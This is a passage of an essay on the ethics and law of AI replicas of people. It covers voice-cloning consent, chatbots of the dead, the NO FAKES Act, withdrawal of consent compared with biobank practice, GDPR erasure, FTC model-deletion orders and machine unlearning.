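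Adding a chatbot calls for a longer conversation, because it changes the kind of use, the audience and the source of the sentences. Adding the word "chatbot" to the list of uses would not be enough. She should test it herself, preferably answering some of the questions before she hears its replies, and then agree to the limits on its subjects and how it can be stopped. A three-month trial would give her transcripts of real calls to judge it by.

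If the publisher wants to use her recordings to train a general speech model, it should explain how this differs from copying her voice and warn her that removing them later may be difficult or impossible. It should also not suggest that refusing will protect her from cloning.

The publisher can regenerate a mispronounced name in a book she has accepted without asking her. A sequel needs only the brief request that the form already provides for, in which she sees the text. If she doesn't speak German, showing her the text of a German translation is not enough, because she can't check what is said in her voice. The publisher could pay a German speaker of her choosing to check it. If a larger company buys the publisher, books already on sale can stay on sale, but the new owner should ask her before making anything else with her voice.

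A publisher has less reason than a biobank to object to making so many requests, because it may have only a few dozen narrators and already writes to them about money. If the actor does not reply, the publisher can hire somebody else or record the book in the ordinary way, so it does not need to treat her silence as agreement.

A more likely danger is that the publisher puts every item on one page and gives her the job only if she accepts them all. Some items do belong together, because the publisher cannot narrate a book with her voice model unless she agrees to the source data and to the making of the model, just as the CHRIS study cannot enrol someone who refuses to let it store samples. But the publisher can produce the audiobook without training a general speech model or selling her voice to a railway, so she should be able to refuse those uses and still get the work.

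She also needs a way to follow what happens after she signs. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) recommends that people whose voices are cloned be able to track, update and retract their consent. For one actor and one publisher, this could be a shared page that lists each book, the date, the fee and any request she has not yet answered. If the publisher later licenses the voice to other companies with her permission, each would have to report its uses on the same page and should lose its licence if it doesn't.

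## When consent is insufficient, unnecessary or impossible to obtain

The actor's consent form is designed for a living adult who is able to refuse and is the only person with a stake in her voice. Suppose instead that a man dies without ever mentioning AI, and his widow builds a chatbot from fourteen years of his messages. She keeps it on her own laptop and talks to it in the evenings. He did not agree to this and cannot agree now, and some of the messages involve other people, including the couple's nine-year-old daughter. Yet it is far from obvious that the widow wrongs anybody.

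Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* sorts replicas into four types, according to whether the person is living or dead and whether they consented. The widow's chatbot is the same type as an advertisement in which a dead actor promotes a casino he would have hated, since both replicate a dead person who did not consent. Something besides consent must explain why the two seem so different.

### Five conditions for a permissible replica

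The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm treat consent as one condition among five. Danaher sets out their "minimally viable permissibility principle" on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024). Under the principle, people may make and use a replica if:

1. the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
2. it has at least some positive value;
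3. the people who interact with it know what it is;
4. somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
5. the occasion does not call for the real person's presence.

Danaher and Nyholm wanted conditions for copying a person that people with very different moral theories could accept. They require consent because people have a legitimate interest in controlling copies of themselves, and because a consent rule makes identity theft and fraud harder. The person must know who is copying her and why. She should be able to try the replica before anyone else uses it, veto it if she dislikes it, and withdraw her consent later. Its makers must ask her again before they change its form or use.

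They consider the objection that if I may pin my boss's picture to my bedroom door and throw darts at it, I may also build a replica of him for the same private purpose. They answer that a replica is hard to keep private and takes far more personal data to build than a picture does. This is a good answer in the case of a clerk who secretly collects his boss's emails, but a weaker one in the case of the widow, who already has the messages and does not want to share them.

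The requirement of positive value is easy to meet. A replica of yourself that amuses you when you are alone is valuable enough. But other people must be able to recognise the value, so a fraudster's profits do not count, and a replica built to torment somebody does not meet the requirement.

Telling people that they are dealing with a replica helps protect them. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a replica of your doctor telling you that you have cancer and should put your affairs in order. You would probably take this more seriously if you believed your doctor was speaking. Even if you trust machines more than doctors, you still need to know which one you are hearing. The person copied may also need to be told, since someone with dementia might not understand that a replica of herself is a replica.

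Danaher and Nyholm expect reducing the risks to be the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy, as the music industry learned. They would by default give responsibility for this to whoever has most control over the replica's effects, though they think it should sometimes fall on whoever profits most, such as an employer. They do not say how much risk is acceptable, so two people could accept the principle and still disagree about whether many actual replicas satisfy it.

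A man who is too busy to talk to his wife in the evenings and sends a replica instead has missed the point of the conversation, which is for him to listen to her. Customs differ on when personal presence matters. Many people would think it disrespectful to pay strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral, but in Taiwan it can be a mark of respect.

These conditions explain how the audiobook publisher could have the actor's full consent and still act wrongly. If the publisher uses her replica to telephone lonely customers who believe they are talking to her, it deceives them even if she agreed to the calls.

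Danaher and Nyholm claim only that the five conditions are sufficient, so a replica that fails one may still be permissible for some other reason. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, read the principle more strictly, as a set of minimum requirements, and conclude that people should avoid making a replica that does not meet them. Their reading implies that the widow should delete her chatbot, but under the original wording she may still be able to justify it in another, less simple way.

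Hurshman and colleagues, including Nyholm, have since proposed a framework based on harm and proportionality. It gives permission, transparency, authenticity and access different weight in different settings, such as medicine, entertainment and memorials. This suits the widow's case better, since a lack of signed consent seems less serious in her home than in an advertisement. But a company can also use this flexibility to argue that its own setting deserves a lower standard.

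### People who appear in someone else's messages

Danaher and Nyholm require consent only from the person copied. Their principle takes other people into account when they talk to the replica or when it might harm them. However, the husband's messages contain things his sister told him about her miscarriage and details of a friend's debts that the friend had shared with him. He could not have consented on their behalf.

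Deleting the other half of each conversation does not always remove what the other person disclosed. The husband's reply, "I'm so sorry about the baby", still reveals what his sister told him. Memories also reveal things about other people. Stanford's participants spent two hours telling their life stories, which is hard to do without describing parents, children or former spouses whom the researchers never interviewed.

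Requiring consent from everyone a person has ever mentioned would be too strict, because then hardly anyone could publish a memoir. But a memoirist decides what to tell about her sister and can leave out her sister's miscarriage. Nobody makes that decision each time a chatbot replies, so an innocent question may bring out a secret in the source data. The risk therefore depends largely on who can use the chatbot. If only a widow uses it, and it was built only from messages her husband sent her, it can reveal little that she did not already know. If she adds his messages to his sister, she may learn things he chose not to tell her. If she uploads the messages to a company's server, the company will also have them.

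So the widow should use only their own correspondence. A company that offers such chatbots to the public should do more than filter out correspondents' names, because users often know who "my sister" is.

### Performers who cannot afford to refuse

Danaher and Nyholm list several risks of replicas, including that an employer could fire a worker and keep using her replica. They accept that for some jobs an employer would prefer a purpose-built system without her faults. But they think that copying a good worker may be the quickest way to get a good machine, and that in some industries customers pay for a particular star.

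Performers also put pressure on one another, without meaning to. Suppose a publisher releases 100 audiobooks a year and divides them equally among ten narrators at $3,000 a book, so each earns $30,000. It then offers $1,000 for each book read by a narrator's voice model, and gives all the work to those who accept. If *k* narrators accept, each of them earns

$$\frac{100}{k} \times \$1{,}000$$

and the others earn nothing. A narrator who accepts alone gets $100,000. If all ten accept, each gets $10,000. Whatever the others do, each narrator earns more by accepting, yet together they end up with a third of their former income. They would spend less time in the studio, which is worth something, but probably not to a narrator who cannot find other work for those hours.

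All ten narrators might understand the form perfectly, so better disclosure would not help them. A right to withdraw would not help either, since a narrator who used it would lose her remaining books. A minimum price would help. If the publisher also had to pay $3,000 for a book read by a model, it would have much less reason to favour narrators who accept, and if all ten accepted, their incomes would stay the same. The actors' union obtained something similar in its 2023 film contract.

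A model of one performer can harm others whom nobody has copied. Fenwick and Jurcys cite Miyahara and Shimizu's criticism that Danaher and Nyholm's principle overlooks "functional scarcity", the value a rare talent loses when people clone it. A famous narrator's model could read all 100 books, and the other nine narrators would lose the work without having a contract to refuse. They should not get a veto over the use of her voice, just as they could not have stopped her from working weekends. If their loss calls for a remedy, it has to come from collective bargaining or labour law.

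### Portraits that never needed permission

Biographers, satirists, impressionists and reporters do not need consent from the people they portray. The public benefits from unflattering portraits of powerful people, and audiences can usually tell that a portrait reflects its author's view. If every AI replica required permission, public figures could veto criticism made with replicas, a power they have never had over books or cartoons.

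Much depends, then, on whether a replica differs from older kinds of portrait. It can be far more realistic and can answer questions the person was never asked.

A criminal case in Arizona is the best evidence so far of what a realistic AI likeness can do. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write a statement for the sentencing. The Copper Courier reported that she instead wrote a script for her brother, and the court watched an AI likeness of him deliver it. In the video, he tells Horcasitas that he believes in forgiveness.

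The family was open about how it had made the video. In its opening, the figure says he is a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal court's opinion. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family argued on appeal that the video clearly credited Pelkey's sister and was no different from any other video shown at a sentencing.

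The judge knew all this but still told the family that "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", and remarked that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that he then imposed the maximum of ten and a half years, though prosecutors had asked for nine. The conviction stands, but on 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing because the video was not reliable (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*).

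The length of the sentence does not prove that the video made it harsher, because the family had also demanded the maximum and the figure in the video urged forgiveness. The judge's remarks are stronger evidence of the video's influence, because he spoke as though the script reflected the brother's wishes, although he knew the sister had written it. If an experienced judge can do this after an explicit announcement, a caption in the corner of a video will not do much to stop other viewers from doing the same.

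A replica that can answer new questions causes a different problem, because it produces sentences that nobody has checked and that perhaps only one person will ever read. By contrast, critics can check a published biography, and the biographer has to answer for her mistakes. A museum might have hours of filmed testimony from a Holocaust survivor. A system that plays the closest recorded answer to a visitor's question uses only what she said, but one that composes new answers in her voice might invent a detail about the camp, which Holocaust deniers could use to discredit her. The survivor agreed to give testimony, and an invented answer is not testimony, even if the museum uses it to educate people.

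Research should be considered separately because the people it simulates may never be depicted in public. When researchers simulate thousands of social media users and publish only totals, they don't publicly attribute statements to any particular person. Requiring consent could also bias the sample, since people who answer a request may differ from those who ignore it. This is a fair case for going without individual consent, unless the researchers keep or share working models of the individuals after they have their totals.

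Creators of fixed works have a good case for proceeding without consent if they make clear that the work is theirs and do not present the replica as evidence of what the person thinks. The case is much weaker for a replica that converses. A newspaper could fairly publish a satirical video of a minister who refuses interviews, but it should not interview a replica of him and print the answers as his likely views.

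### What the NO FAKES Act would exempt

The bill begins with realism. The U.S. Senate committee's version from June 2026 covers only computer-generated replicas that are "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person. A human impressionist or a crude cartoon would not need an exemption. For realistic replicas, it excludes:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it;
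- documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part;
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest";
- fleeting or negligible uses;
- advertisements for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to the work.

None of these exclusions would apply to sexually explicit replicas. A separate exclusion would protect nonprofit libraries and archives that meet certain conditions, and accredited nonprofit schools and universities acting without a commercial purpose. An "AI-generated" label is not a defence in itself, but it might help a documentary maker show that she gave no false impression.

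The sponsors paid much less attention to replicas that answer questions. A replica of a dead president that made up its replies might still count as a "biographical" portrayal, provided visitors knew they were not hearing a real recording.

Free-speech critics have concentrated on how replicas would be removed from the internet. Online platforms could avoid liability by removing a replica after a complaint. The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* reports that open-internet groups criticised earlier versions of the bill for giving the poster no formal way to object. The 2026 bill adds a counter-notice. The poster must sign it by hand in front of a notary, give an address and telephone number, and agree that the complainant can sue in federal court. The platform sends the complainant a copy. If it chooses to restore the material, it must wait at least 14 days, and if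 the complainant sues, it must take the material down again.

This procedure is a poor remedy for political satire. If a platform removes a video ten days before an election, the satirist cannot use the procedure to get it back before the vote, and an anonymous satirist would have to identify himself to the politician he is mocking. The platform risks damages if it leaves up an unauthorised replica, but the bill does not oblige it to restore a lawful one. Complainants could also dispute whether a parody is "consistent with the public interest", since plenty of good parody is meant only to be funny.

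However, a complainant who did not consider in good faith whether an exclusion applied would owe at least $25,000. That should deter careless complaints from celebrities' lawyers, although the person who posted the video would first have to win a lawsuit. These objections to the procedure don't justify a company using somebody's voice to sell insurance without consent, and Congress could meet many of them by requiring faster restoration of videos that are plainly satire.

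The widow does not need any of the exclusions, because the bill does not cover a text-only chatbot that she keeps to herself. Realism is less dangerous for her than in a courtroom, because she has no audience to mislead. But answers that her husband never gave are still a danger. If she asks whether he would want her to sell the house, she may take the reply as his opinion, much as Fell's participants came to trust agents that only partly shared their preferences.

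### Who can give permission for the dead

One position is that nobody has authority over a dead person's likeness, so anyone may copy it. European data law comes close to this. In *From bones to bytes*, Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) found that neither the General Data Protection Regulation nor the EU's AI Act gives rights to the dead, though member states can add their own protection. They compare this with the old trade in corpses for medical schools. A professor in Dublin is said to have told his students that taking a stocking with the body was "a hanging matter", but that no law could touch them if they took only the body.

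On this view, the widow may keep her chatbot, but a company may also collect her husband's public posts and offer her a subscription to a chatbot that imitates him in the week of his funeral. Few people who sympathise with her would accept that, so they need a principle that distinguishes the two cases.

Another possibility is to follow the person's own instructions. Cunneen and colleagues propose advance directives for data, trustees to carry them out, and a right to have one's digital twin continued or erased. They also suggest a data-donor card, like the one for organ donors. This approach respects what the person chose, as Dennett's researchers did when they deleted his model after his death.

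Instructions have two weaknesses that are well known in biobanking. A donor card amounts to broad consent, so it needs the same safeguards, but its holder will not be able to read the yearly report. People can also change their minds and forget to update the form, so an instruction signed at 30 may not be what the person wants at 70.

The most common difficulty is that the dead person left no instructions. Danaher and Nyholm advise getting consent before death. Without it, they suggest that nobody should make a replica for some period, perhaps comparable to the 70 years that copyright commonly lasts, after which anyone may. They allow exceptions, such as research on a well-known politician. A 70-year wait would in effect ban a widow from making a replica of her husband, since almost everyone who missed him would be dead by the time it ended. A waiting period makes more sense as protection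 against strangers than against the people he sent messages to.

The remaining candidate is the estate. Under the NO FAKES Act, the right over a person's voice and likeness would pass to heirs like other property, even if the person had never made money from it. The right would last ten years after death, and the heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they showed authorised public use in the previous two years. The June version of the bill counts keeping an old recording or film on sale as public use, so a singer's estate could renew almost automatically, while the husband's family would normally lose the right after ten years.

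Heirs could also sell the right outright, which the person could not have done while alive. He could, in his will, leave the right to somebody he trusted, but the bill has no provision for an instruction that nobody ever make a replica of him.

Estates are well placed to challenge unauthorised use of a dead person's voice, as a lawsuit over Elvis Presley's shows. On 6 November 2026, the holders of rights in his music, name and image sued Suno, whose AI generates songs, in a federal court in California. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they rely on copyright and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples. They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts naming specific artists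 and screens uploaded audio for misuse. The court has not yet decided the case.

Elvis Presley died in 1977, so he could not have had an opinion about song generators. His estate can object to a company profiting from his voice without knowing what he would have thought. But if the estate licensed a new album in his voice, its permission would be no better evidence of his wishes than its objection. An estate can make money by granting permission, so its permission deserves more suspicion than its refusal.

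The widow's case has the same problem. If she inherited everything, she would be asking herself for permission. If her husband's old will left everything to an estranged brother, the brother would hold the right, even though he might know nothing about what her husband wanted. Inheritance is a poor way to decide who may talk to a chatbot at home, though it is a sensible way to decide who may sue an advertiser.

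The three positions work better together. A clear refusal by the dead person should bind everybody, including the widow, because nobody else has a better claim to decide. If he left no instructions, the estate should be able to stop public and commercial replicas, and a close relative should be free to make a private one from messages he sent her. She should not publish it or use it to settle what he would have wanted in a dispute over his will. The Pelkey family had as good a claim as anyone to speak about their brother, but the appeal court still found the video unreliable.

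### What parents may authorise for a child

Parents consent to medical treatment for children because the treatment usually cannot wait until the child is old enough to decide. Most replicas can wait. One exception would be a girl whose illness will take away her speech. Her parents may surely have her recorded now and a voice model built, so that she can later speak through a device in something like her own voice. She needs the model during childhood and will be the one using it. A toy company that wants her voice for a talking doll can instead hire an adult to imitate a child, or do without.

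Parents who agree to a child's performance in a film agree to little more when they let the studio repair a few of her lines with a replica. Letting the studio make two more films without her, using the replica, is a much bigger decision because she will grow up with performances she never gave.

The NO FAKES Act would set stricter terms for minors than for adults. A child's licence could last at most five years and would end sooner if she turned 18. A court would also have to approve it, which makes sense because a parent who manages a child's career, or earns money from a family video channel, has a conflict of interest. An authorised representative could sign for the child without her agreement, but her agreement should be required, at least once she is old enough to understand that a machine will speak as her. If a 12-year-old refuses a replica for an advertisement, her parents have no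 good reason to overrule her.

The bill leaves gaps in its protection of children. A collective agreement that covers replicas would displace all of these rules, including the one that ends the licence at 18, so a child's protection would depend on what the union had negotiated. The special terms also apply only to a "living individual" under 18. Parents would need a judge's approval to license their living daughter's voice, but if she died, they would normally inherit the right and could license it without that approval.

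When a child performer's licence ends at 18, finished works could stay in circulation, which is reasonable for a film with a large cast. But the bill does not require the studio to delete its model of her. The studio could keep the file and offer her a new contract on her birthday, and she would start her adult career negotiating with a company that already had her voice. A better rule would also end the studio's permission to keep the model, unless she agreed to that as an adult.

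The chatbot reproduces the widow's husband, but it may also draw on messages their daughter wrote to him when she was nine. The widow can reasonably allow that while the chatbot stays on the laptop. When the daughter grows up, she should be able to have her messages removed, even if her father's replies make less sense without them.

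## What a person can take back by withdrawing consent

By the time an actor withdraws her consent to be modelled, a company may have copied her recordings, trained a model on them and sold the results. Biobanks have handled withdrawal requests for much longer than voice companies have, and they have learned to tell people fairly precisely what they can take back.

### How people leave a biobank

The right to withdraw began as a way to stop what was being done to a person's body. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors and let a subject end an experiment if he felt unable to go on. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, turned this into a right to leave at any time without reprisal. In 2003, a UNESCO declaration added that researchers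 should treat a departing person's genetic data and samples as that person wished. International guidelines for epidemiology gave participants less control in 2009. They require researchers to stop collecting new data about someone who withdraws, but let them keep the data they already hold if they said at the start that they would.

Some biobanks offer all-or-nothing withdrawal, in which a donor either stays or leaves altogether. Others offer tiered withdrawal, which lets her end some parts of the arrangement and continue with the rest. Melham and colleagues compared five large biobanks. They classed those in Canada, the Netherlands and Norway as all-or-nothing, and UK Biobank and Sweden's LifeGene as tiered.

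UK Biobank currently offers three levels:

- No further contact: it stops writing to her, but keeps using her samples and collecting new information from her health records.
- No further access: it also stops collecting new information, but researchers can still use what it has.
- No further use: it also destroys her samples and information, so that researchers can no longer use them.

The names of these levels of withdrawal can mislead. Two other British programmes both offer "partial withdrawal", but Our Future Health then stops collecting new information from a person's health records, while Genomics England continues to collect it.

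Even the fullest withdrawal does not undo completed research. Once a donor's blood pressure is part of a published average, nobody can separate it from the result, and other scientists may need a record of the original data to check that result. The Norwegian biobank HUNT also lets projects already under way keep a departing donor's coded data, so that its research partners can count on finishing. Withdrawal from a biobank therefore mostly keeps a donor's data out of studies that have not yet begun. The donor loses little by this, because nobody can learn anything about her from an average over thousands of people.

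Copies are a more serious problem. For years UK Biobank let approved researchers download most of its data, under a contract that told them to delete it when their project ended. In April 2026, it discovered that people in China were offering participants' data, without names, for sale. Those data had come from its newer online platform, but its oversight committee was also concerned about the old downloads. The committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), recommended removing them from researchers "as far as possible", with audits to check.

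Withdrawal is easier to enforce when files are kept on an online platform. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes rules, due to start on 1 April 2026, under which researchers lose access to shared files that include a participant who has withdrawn until they accept an update. Access can't be cut off this way for a file on somebody's own computer, whether it contains participant data or a voice model.

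### Six things withdrawal could mean

A person who withdraws consent for a model of herself might want any of six things. A company that promises only to "honour withdrawal" hasn't said which of them she will get.

1. **No new data.** The company stops recording her and stops collecting her calls or messages. It can promise this outright, because it only has to refrain from doing something.
2. **Deletion of the source data.** The company can delete its own copies and require its contractors to delete theirs. It can promise this for copies it has kept track of, but not for recordings that are already public.
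3. **Retirement of the dedicated model.** Whoever hosts the model can switch it off the same day, then delete it and its backups. The company can promise this if the model has never left servers it controls. If customers have downloaded the file, it can only tell them to stop using it and sue those who don't.
4. **Removal of her influence from general models.** Only the developer of a general model can attempt this. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can delete a person from a model's parameters as they would from a database. The standard method is to train a new model without her data, which is usually far too expensive to do for one request. A developer can safely promise to leave her out of the next model, but not to take her out of the present one.
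5. **A block on reproducing her with that system.** The company running the system can refuse requests for her voice or face. It can promise to operate such a block, but not that the block will catch every attempt, and people who run their own copy of the system can remove it.
6. **Recall of published replicas.** A publisher can stop selling a recording and ask shops and websites to take it down. It cannot retrieve the copies that people have saved.

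A person who gets one of these does not automatically get the others. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him. If a stranger used zero-shot cloning, there may be no dedicated model to retire and no training data to remove, so only the block would help her against further attempts with the same system.

UK Biobank's "no further access" and "no further use" options closely match the first two meanings. The block has no equivalent there, because a biobank that has destroyed a donor's blood cannot make more of it.

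### Is each new replica a new act?

Melham and colleagues note that biobank donors do not physically experience the research done with their samples, which is one reason a limited right to withdraw seems fair to them. There is a good argument that someone who has been modelled should have a stronger right.

When an audiobook publisher uses a model of a woman's voice to generate a new chapter, that is a new act, and it presents the words to listeners in her voice. If she has withdrawn consent by then, the publisher no longer has the permission it needs. It is like a surgeon who performs the second of two planned operations after the patient has changed her mind.

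As it stands, this argument is too broad, because every new study of stored blood is also a new act. A replica differs because people attribute its acts to the person it reproduces. If a biobank includes a donor in another study after she has withdrawn, she may have a legitimate complaint, but nobody will ask her why she took part, whereas an actor whose replica recommends a casino will have to explain the recommendation to her friends.

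A defender of binding contracts could reply that people make binding commitments all the time. A novelist who has sold the film rights to her book cannot cancel the film because she has fallen out with the director, and the defender could ask why the rights to a voice should be different.

One thing a person could take back is the ability to quit. Before voice models existed, an actor who had agreed to read ten books in person could walk out after the sixth. A court might have made her pay for the publisher's losses, but British and American courts do not normally order people to perform personal work. With a voice model, the publisher can produce the remaining books without her. A right to withdraw would let her stop this, but with the same obligation to pay.

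The comparison is imperfect, since courts refuse to order performance partly because forced work is degrading, and running a model forces nobody to work. She still has an interest in not being made to speak against her will, but its strength depends on the use. It is strong for advertisements and for a chatbot that makes up its own replies, weaker for a novel whose text she has read and accepted, and very weak for a corrected word in chapter three.

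### People who relied on her consent

Suppose a studio has finished a film in which a replica plays some of an actor's scenes, and she withdraws her consent a week before the release. She had agreed to those scenes, and hundreds of other people have worked on the film. If she could stop the release, her change of mind would harm them.

A finished film, like a completed analysis, was made while the person it depicts still consented. But each screening shows her to a new audience, whereas a published average never showed the donor to anyone. This is a reason to let her approve the final scenes before she is bound. Once she has approved them, the studio should be able to release the film, but it would still need her agreement to generate a new scene for the sequel. None of this protects a studio that deceived her, because she never gave valid consent.

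A buyer who has paid for a fixed term has a different complaint. Suppose a railway pays an actor $36,000 for three years of announcements and she withdraws consent after one. If she keeps all the money, the railway has paid $24,000 for nothing. If she could withdraw without repaying anything, she could also threaten to do so just before a new line opens unless the railway paid more. Buyers would expect this and offer everybody less.

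Money and notice can make up for most of that. She could repay the $24,000 and give the railway two months to find another voice. The railway may also have spent money installing hers, and a contract could set a reasonable sum for that in advance, which should not be so large that she can never afford to leave. A refund would nearly make up the railway's loss, but no payment to her would stop passengers from hearing her voice.

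ReadSpeaker turned Gayanne Potter's voice into an AI voice called "Iona". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, she offered to repay her fee, but the company still refused to stop using her voice. Brady reports in *'AI stole my voice'* that Potter had signed standard terms giving ReadSpeaker the rights in her recordings, although Potter said her agent had messages from 2021 promising not to sell her data to third parties.

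ReadSpeaker had good reason to hold Potter to the contract. It had presumably spent much more on building the voice than it paid her, so her fee alone would not have covered its loss. But a transfer of rights in recordings mainly settles who owns the recordings, which is a separate matter from whether she must accept new sentences in her voice for as long as the company likes. A standard form written for ordinary recordings is poor evidence that she agreed to that.

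ScotRail's decision to drop the AI voice Iona did not require ReadSpeaker to stop selling it to others. The railway's new announcer is also an AI voice, based on an employee's, according to the BBC's *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row* (2025).

### Withdrawal and erasure under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further than a typical voice contract. Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent to the use of her personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Before she consents, the company must tell her that she can withdraw. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, so the GDPR separates past uses from future ones much as biobanks do.

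Article 17 adds a right to erasure. If the company was relying on her consent and has no other legal ground for keeping the data, it must delete the data once she withdraws consent and asks for deletion. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression, some research and legal claims. Article 19 requires the company to tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

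These rights depend heavily on the company's legal ground for using her data. Consent is only one of six grounds in the GDPR. A company can instead claim that it needs the data to perform its contract with her, or that it has a "legitimate interest" in using them. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB), confirms that no ground ranks above another. If the ground is the contract, she has no consent to withdraw under Article 7(3). If it is legitimate interest, she can object, but the company may continue if it shows compelling reasons that override hers.

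Under the board's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company that relied on consent cannot switch to another legal ground when a person withdraws it. Nor can the company hold her to a promise never to withdraw. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not freely given if she cannot withdraw it without detriment, so a heavy exit fee might invalidate the consent. Requiring a refund for the unused part of a term is easier to defend.

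The 2024 opinion matters most for the dedicated model, because it cites a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic her voice as an example of one that cannot be anonymous. Such a model therefore falls under the GDPR, as the recordings do, and a person with a right to erasure has a strong claim to have both deleted.

For general models, what a person can take back depends on the case. The board treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data from it or obtaining such data through ordinary use. The GDPR does not apply to running a model that passes this test. For models that fail it, Bogen and colleagues say that how far Article 17 reaches is still very much up for debate.

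Authorities can act more forcefully if a developer broke the law when it trained the model. They can fine the developer or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The board tells authorities to weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. Retraining the model may be enough.

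The opinion discusses data that a developer used unlawfully from the beginning. It doesn't specifically cover people who consented and later withdrew, whose data was lawful to train on at the time. A speaker who agreed to help train a general model may therefore have a weaker claim against it than one whose recordings the developer took without asking. She would have to argue that the model still contains her data, so keeping and running it is a continuing use that now lacks a legal ground. That argument is plausible if users can call up her voice by name, but much less so if her recordings are a few hours among millions.

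In recommendations from February 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, still accepted that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a trained model. Developers would avoid much of this difficulty by waiting for a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them, as the 2024 opinion suggests, so that people can use their rights while deletion is still simple.

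Potter never learned how much these rights would have let her take back. Her lawyers complained to Britain's Information Commissioner in February 2025, arguing that her voice was identifiable personal data. Brady reports that the regulator declined the case because ReadSpeaker was based in Sweden and had no customers using the voice in Britain. ScotRail bought the voice afterwards.

### American orders to delete models

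The United States has no general equivalent of Article 7(3). But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models as well as data.

The case closest to withdrawal of consent involved Everalbum, a photo storage company. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Everalbum misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and that it kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. A year later, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

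In a 2023 case, the government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon paid $25 million and accepted a ban on creating or improving its products with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

These orders show that deleting a model is a practical remedy, at least when the company controls the model. But they are a poor substitute for a right to withdraw, because all three were settlements over alleged deception or breaches of children's privacy law, and a person who has simply changed her mind cannot apply for one. The orders do give some force to voluntary promises. An American publisher that tells actors it will delete their voice models on request, and then keeps them, risks being accused of deception, much as Everalbum was.

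### If the audiobook actor withdraws

Suppose the actor signed the consent form for three years of narration and wants to stop after eighteen months. The publisher has released six books in her cloned voice and is halfway through a seventh. It is also running an advertisement that she approved separately.

Stopping new recordings is easy. The source data can be only partly deleted, because the narrator's ten hours of recordings are also an audiobook that is still on sale. The publisher can destroy the copies it prepared for training, but it and everyone who bought the audiobook will keep their copies of that.

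She can take back the dedicated model more fully than anything else. The form allowed only the publisher and one hosting company to hold it, so both can delete it and confirm the deletion in writing. She might want to suspend it first. Melham and colleagues observe that leaving a biobank is irreversible, and they suggest letting people return to an earlier level of participation. A publisher can offer this more easily than most, by switching the model off for three months and deleting it only if she still wants that.

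She and the publisher need to agree in advance on a rule for the seventh book. She could let the model finish the text she has already accepted, or read the remaining chapters herself. The publisher has little else to lose, since it pays her for each finished hour and has prepaid only the fee for making the model. She could reasonably return half of that fee, since half the term is left.

If she had separately agreed to the training of a general speech model, the publisher could only leave her out of the next version. A month's delay before training would have given her a real chance to reconsider.

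The publisher can also block its own systems from producing her voice again. This would stop an employee from making a new clone from the old audiobook, but it wouldn't stop a stranger from doing so with other software.

The six finished books can stay on sale, as the form says. She accepted each text, and a listener who buys one next year will hear a novel she agreed to narrate. The advertisement is different, because listeners hear her voice recommend the product again each time it airs. If the bank it promotes turns out to have cheated its customers, the publisher should take it off the air at once, even if the bank has paid until Christmas.

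## Whether a trained model can be made to stop reproducing someone

Suppose the audiobook actor had also let the publisher train a general speech model on her ten hours of recordings, and now regrets it. She might want her recordings to stop influencing the model, or the model to stop speaking in her voice. Researchers call both "unlearning", but Bogen and colleagues treat them as separate goals. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppression prevents a model from producing particular outputs, whatever its parameters hold.

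A developer can achieve suppression or removal without achieving both. A filter that refuses requests for the actor's voice suppresses it but leaves in place everything the model learned from her recordings. Bogen and colleagues used Spiderman to illustrate removal without suppression, and it has happened with Mickey Mouse. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, left unlicensed pictures of him out of the training data, but some people's own photographs showed him, and the generator can still draw him recognisably.

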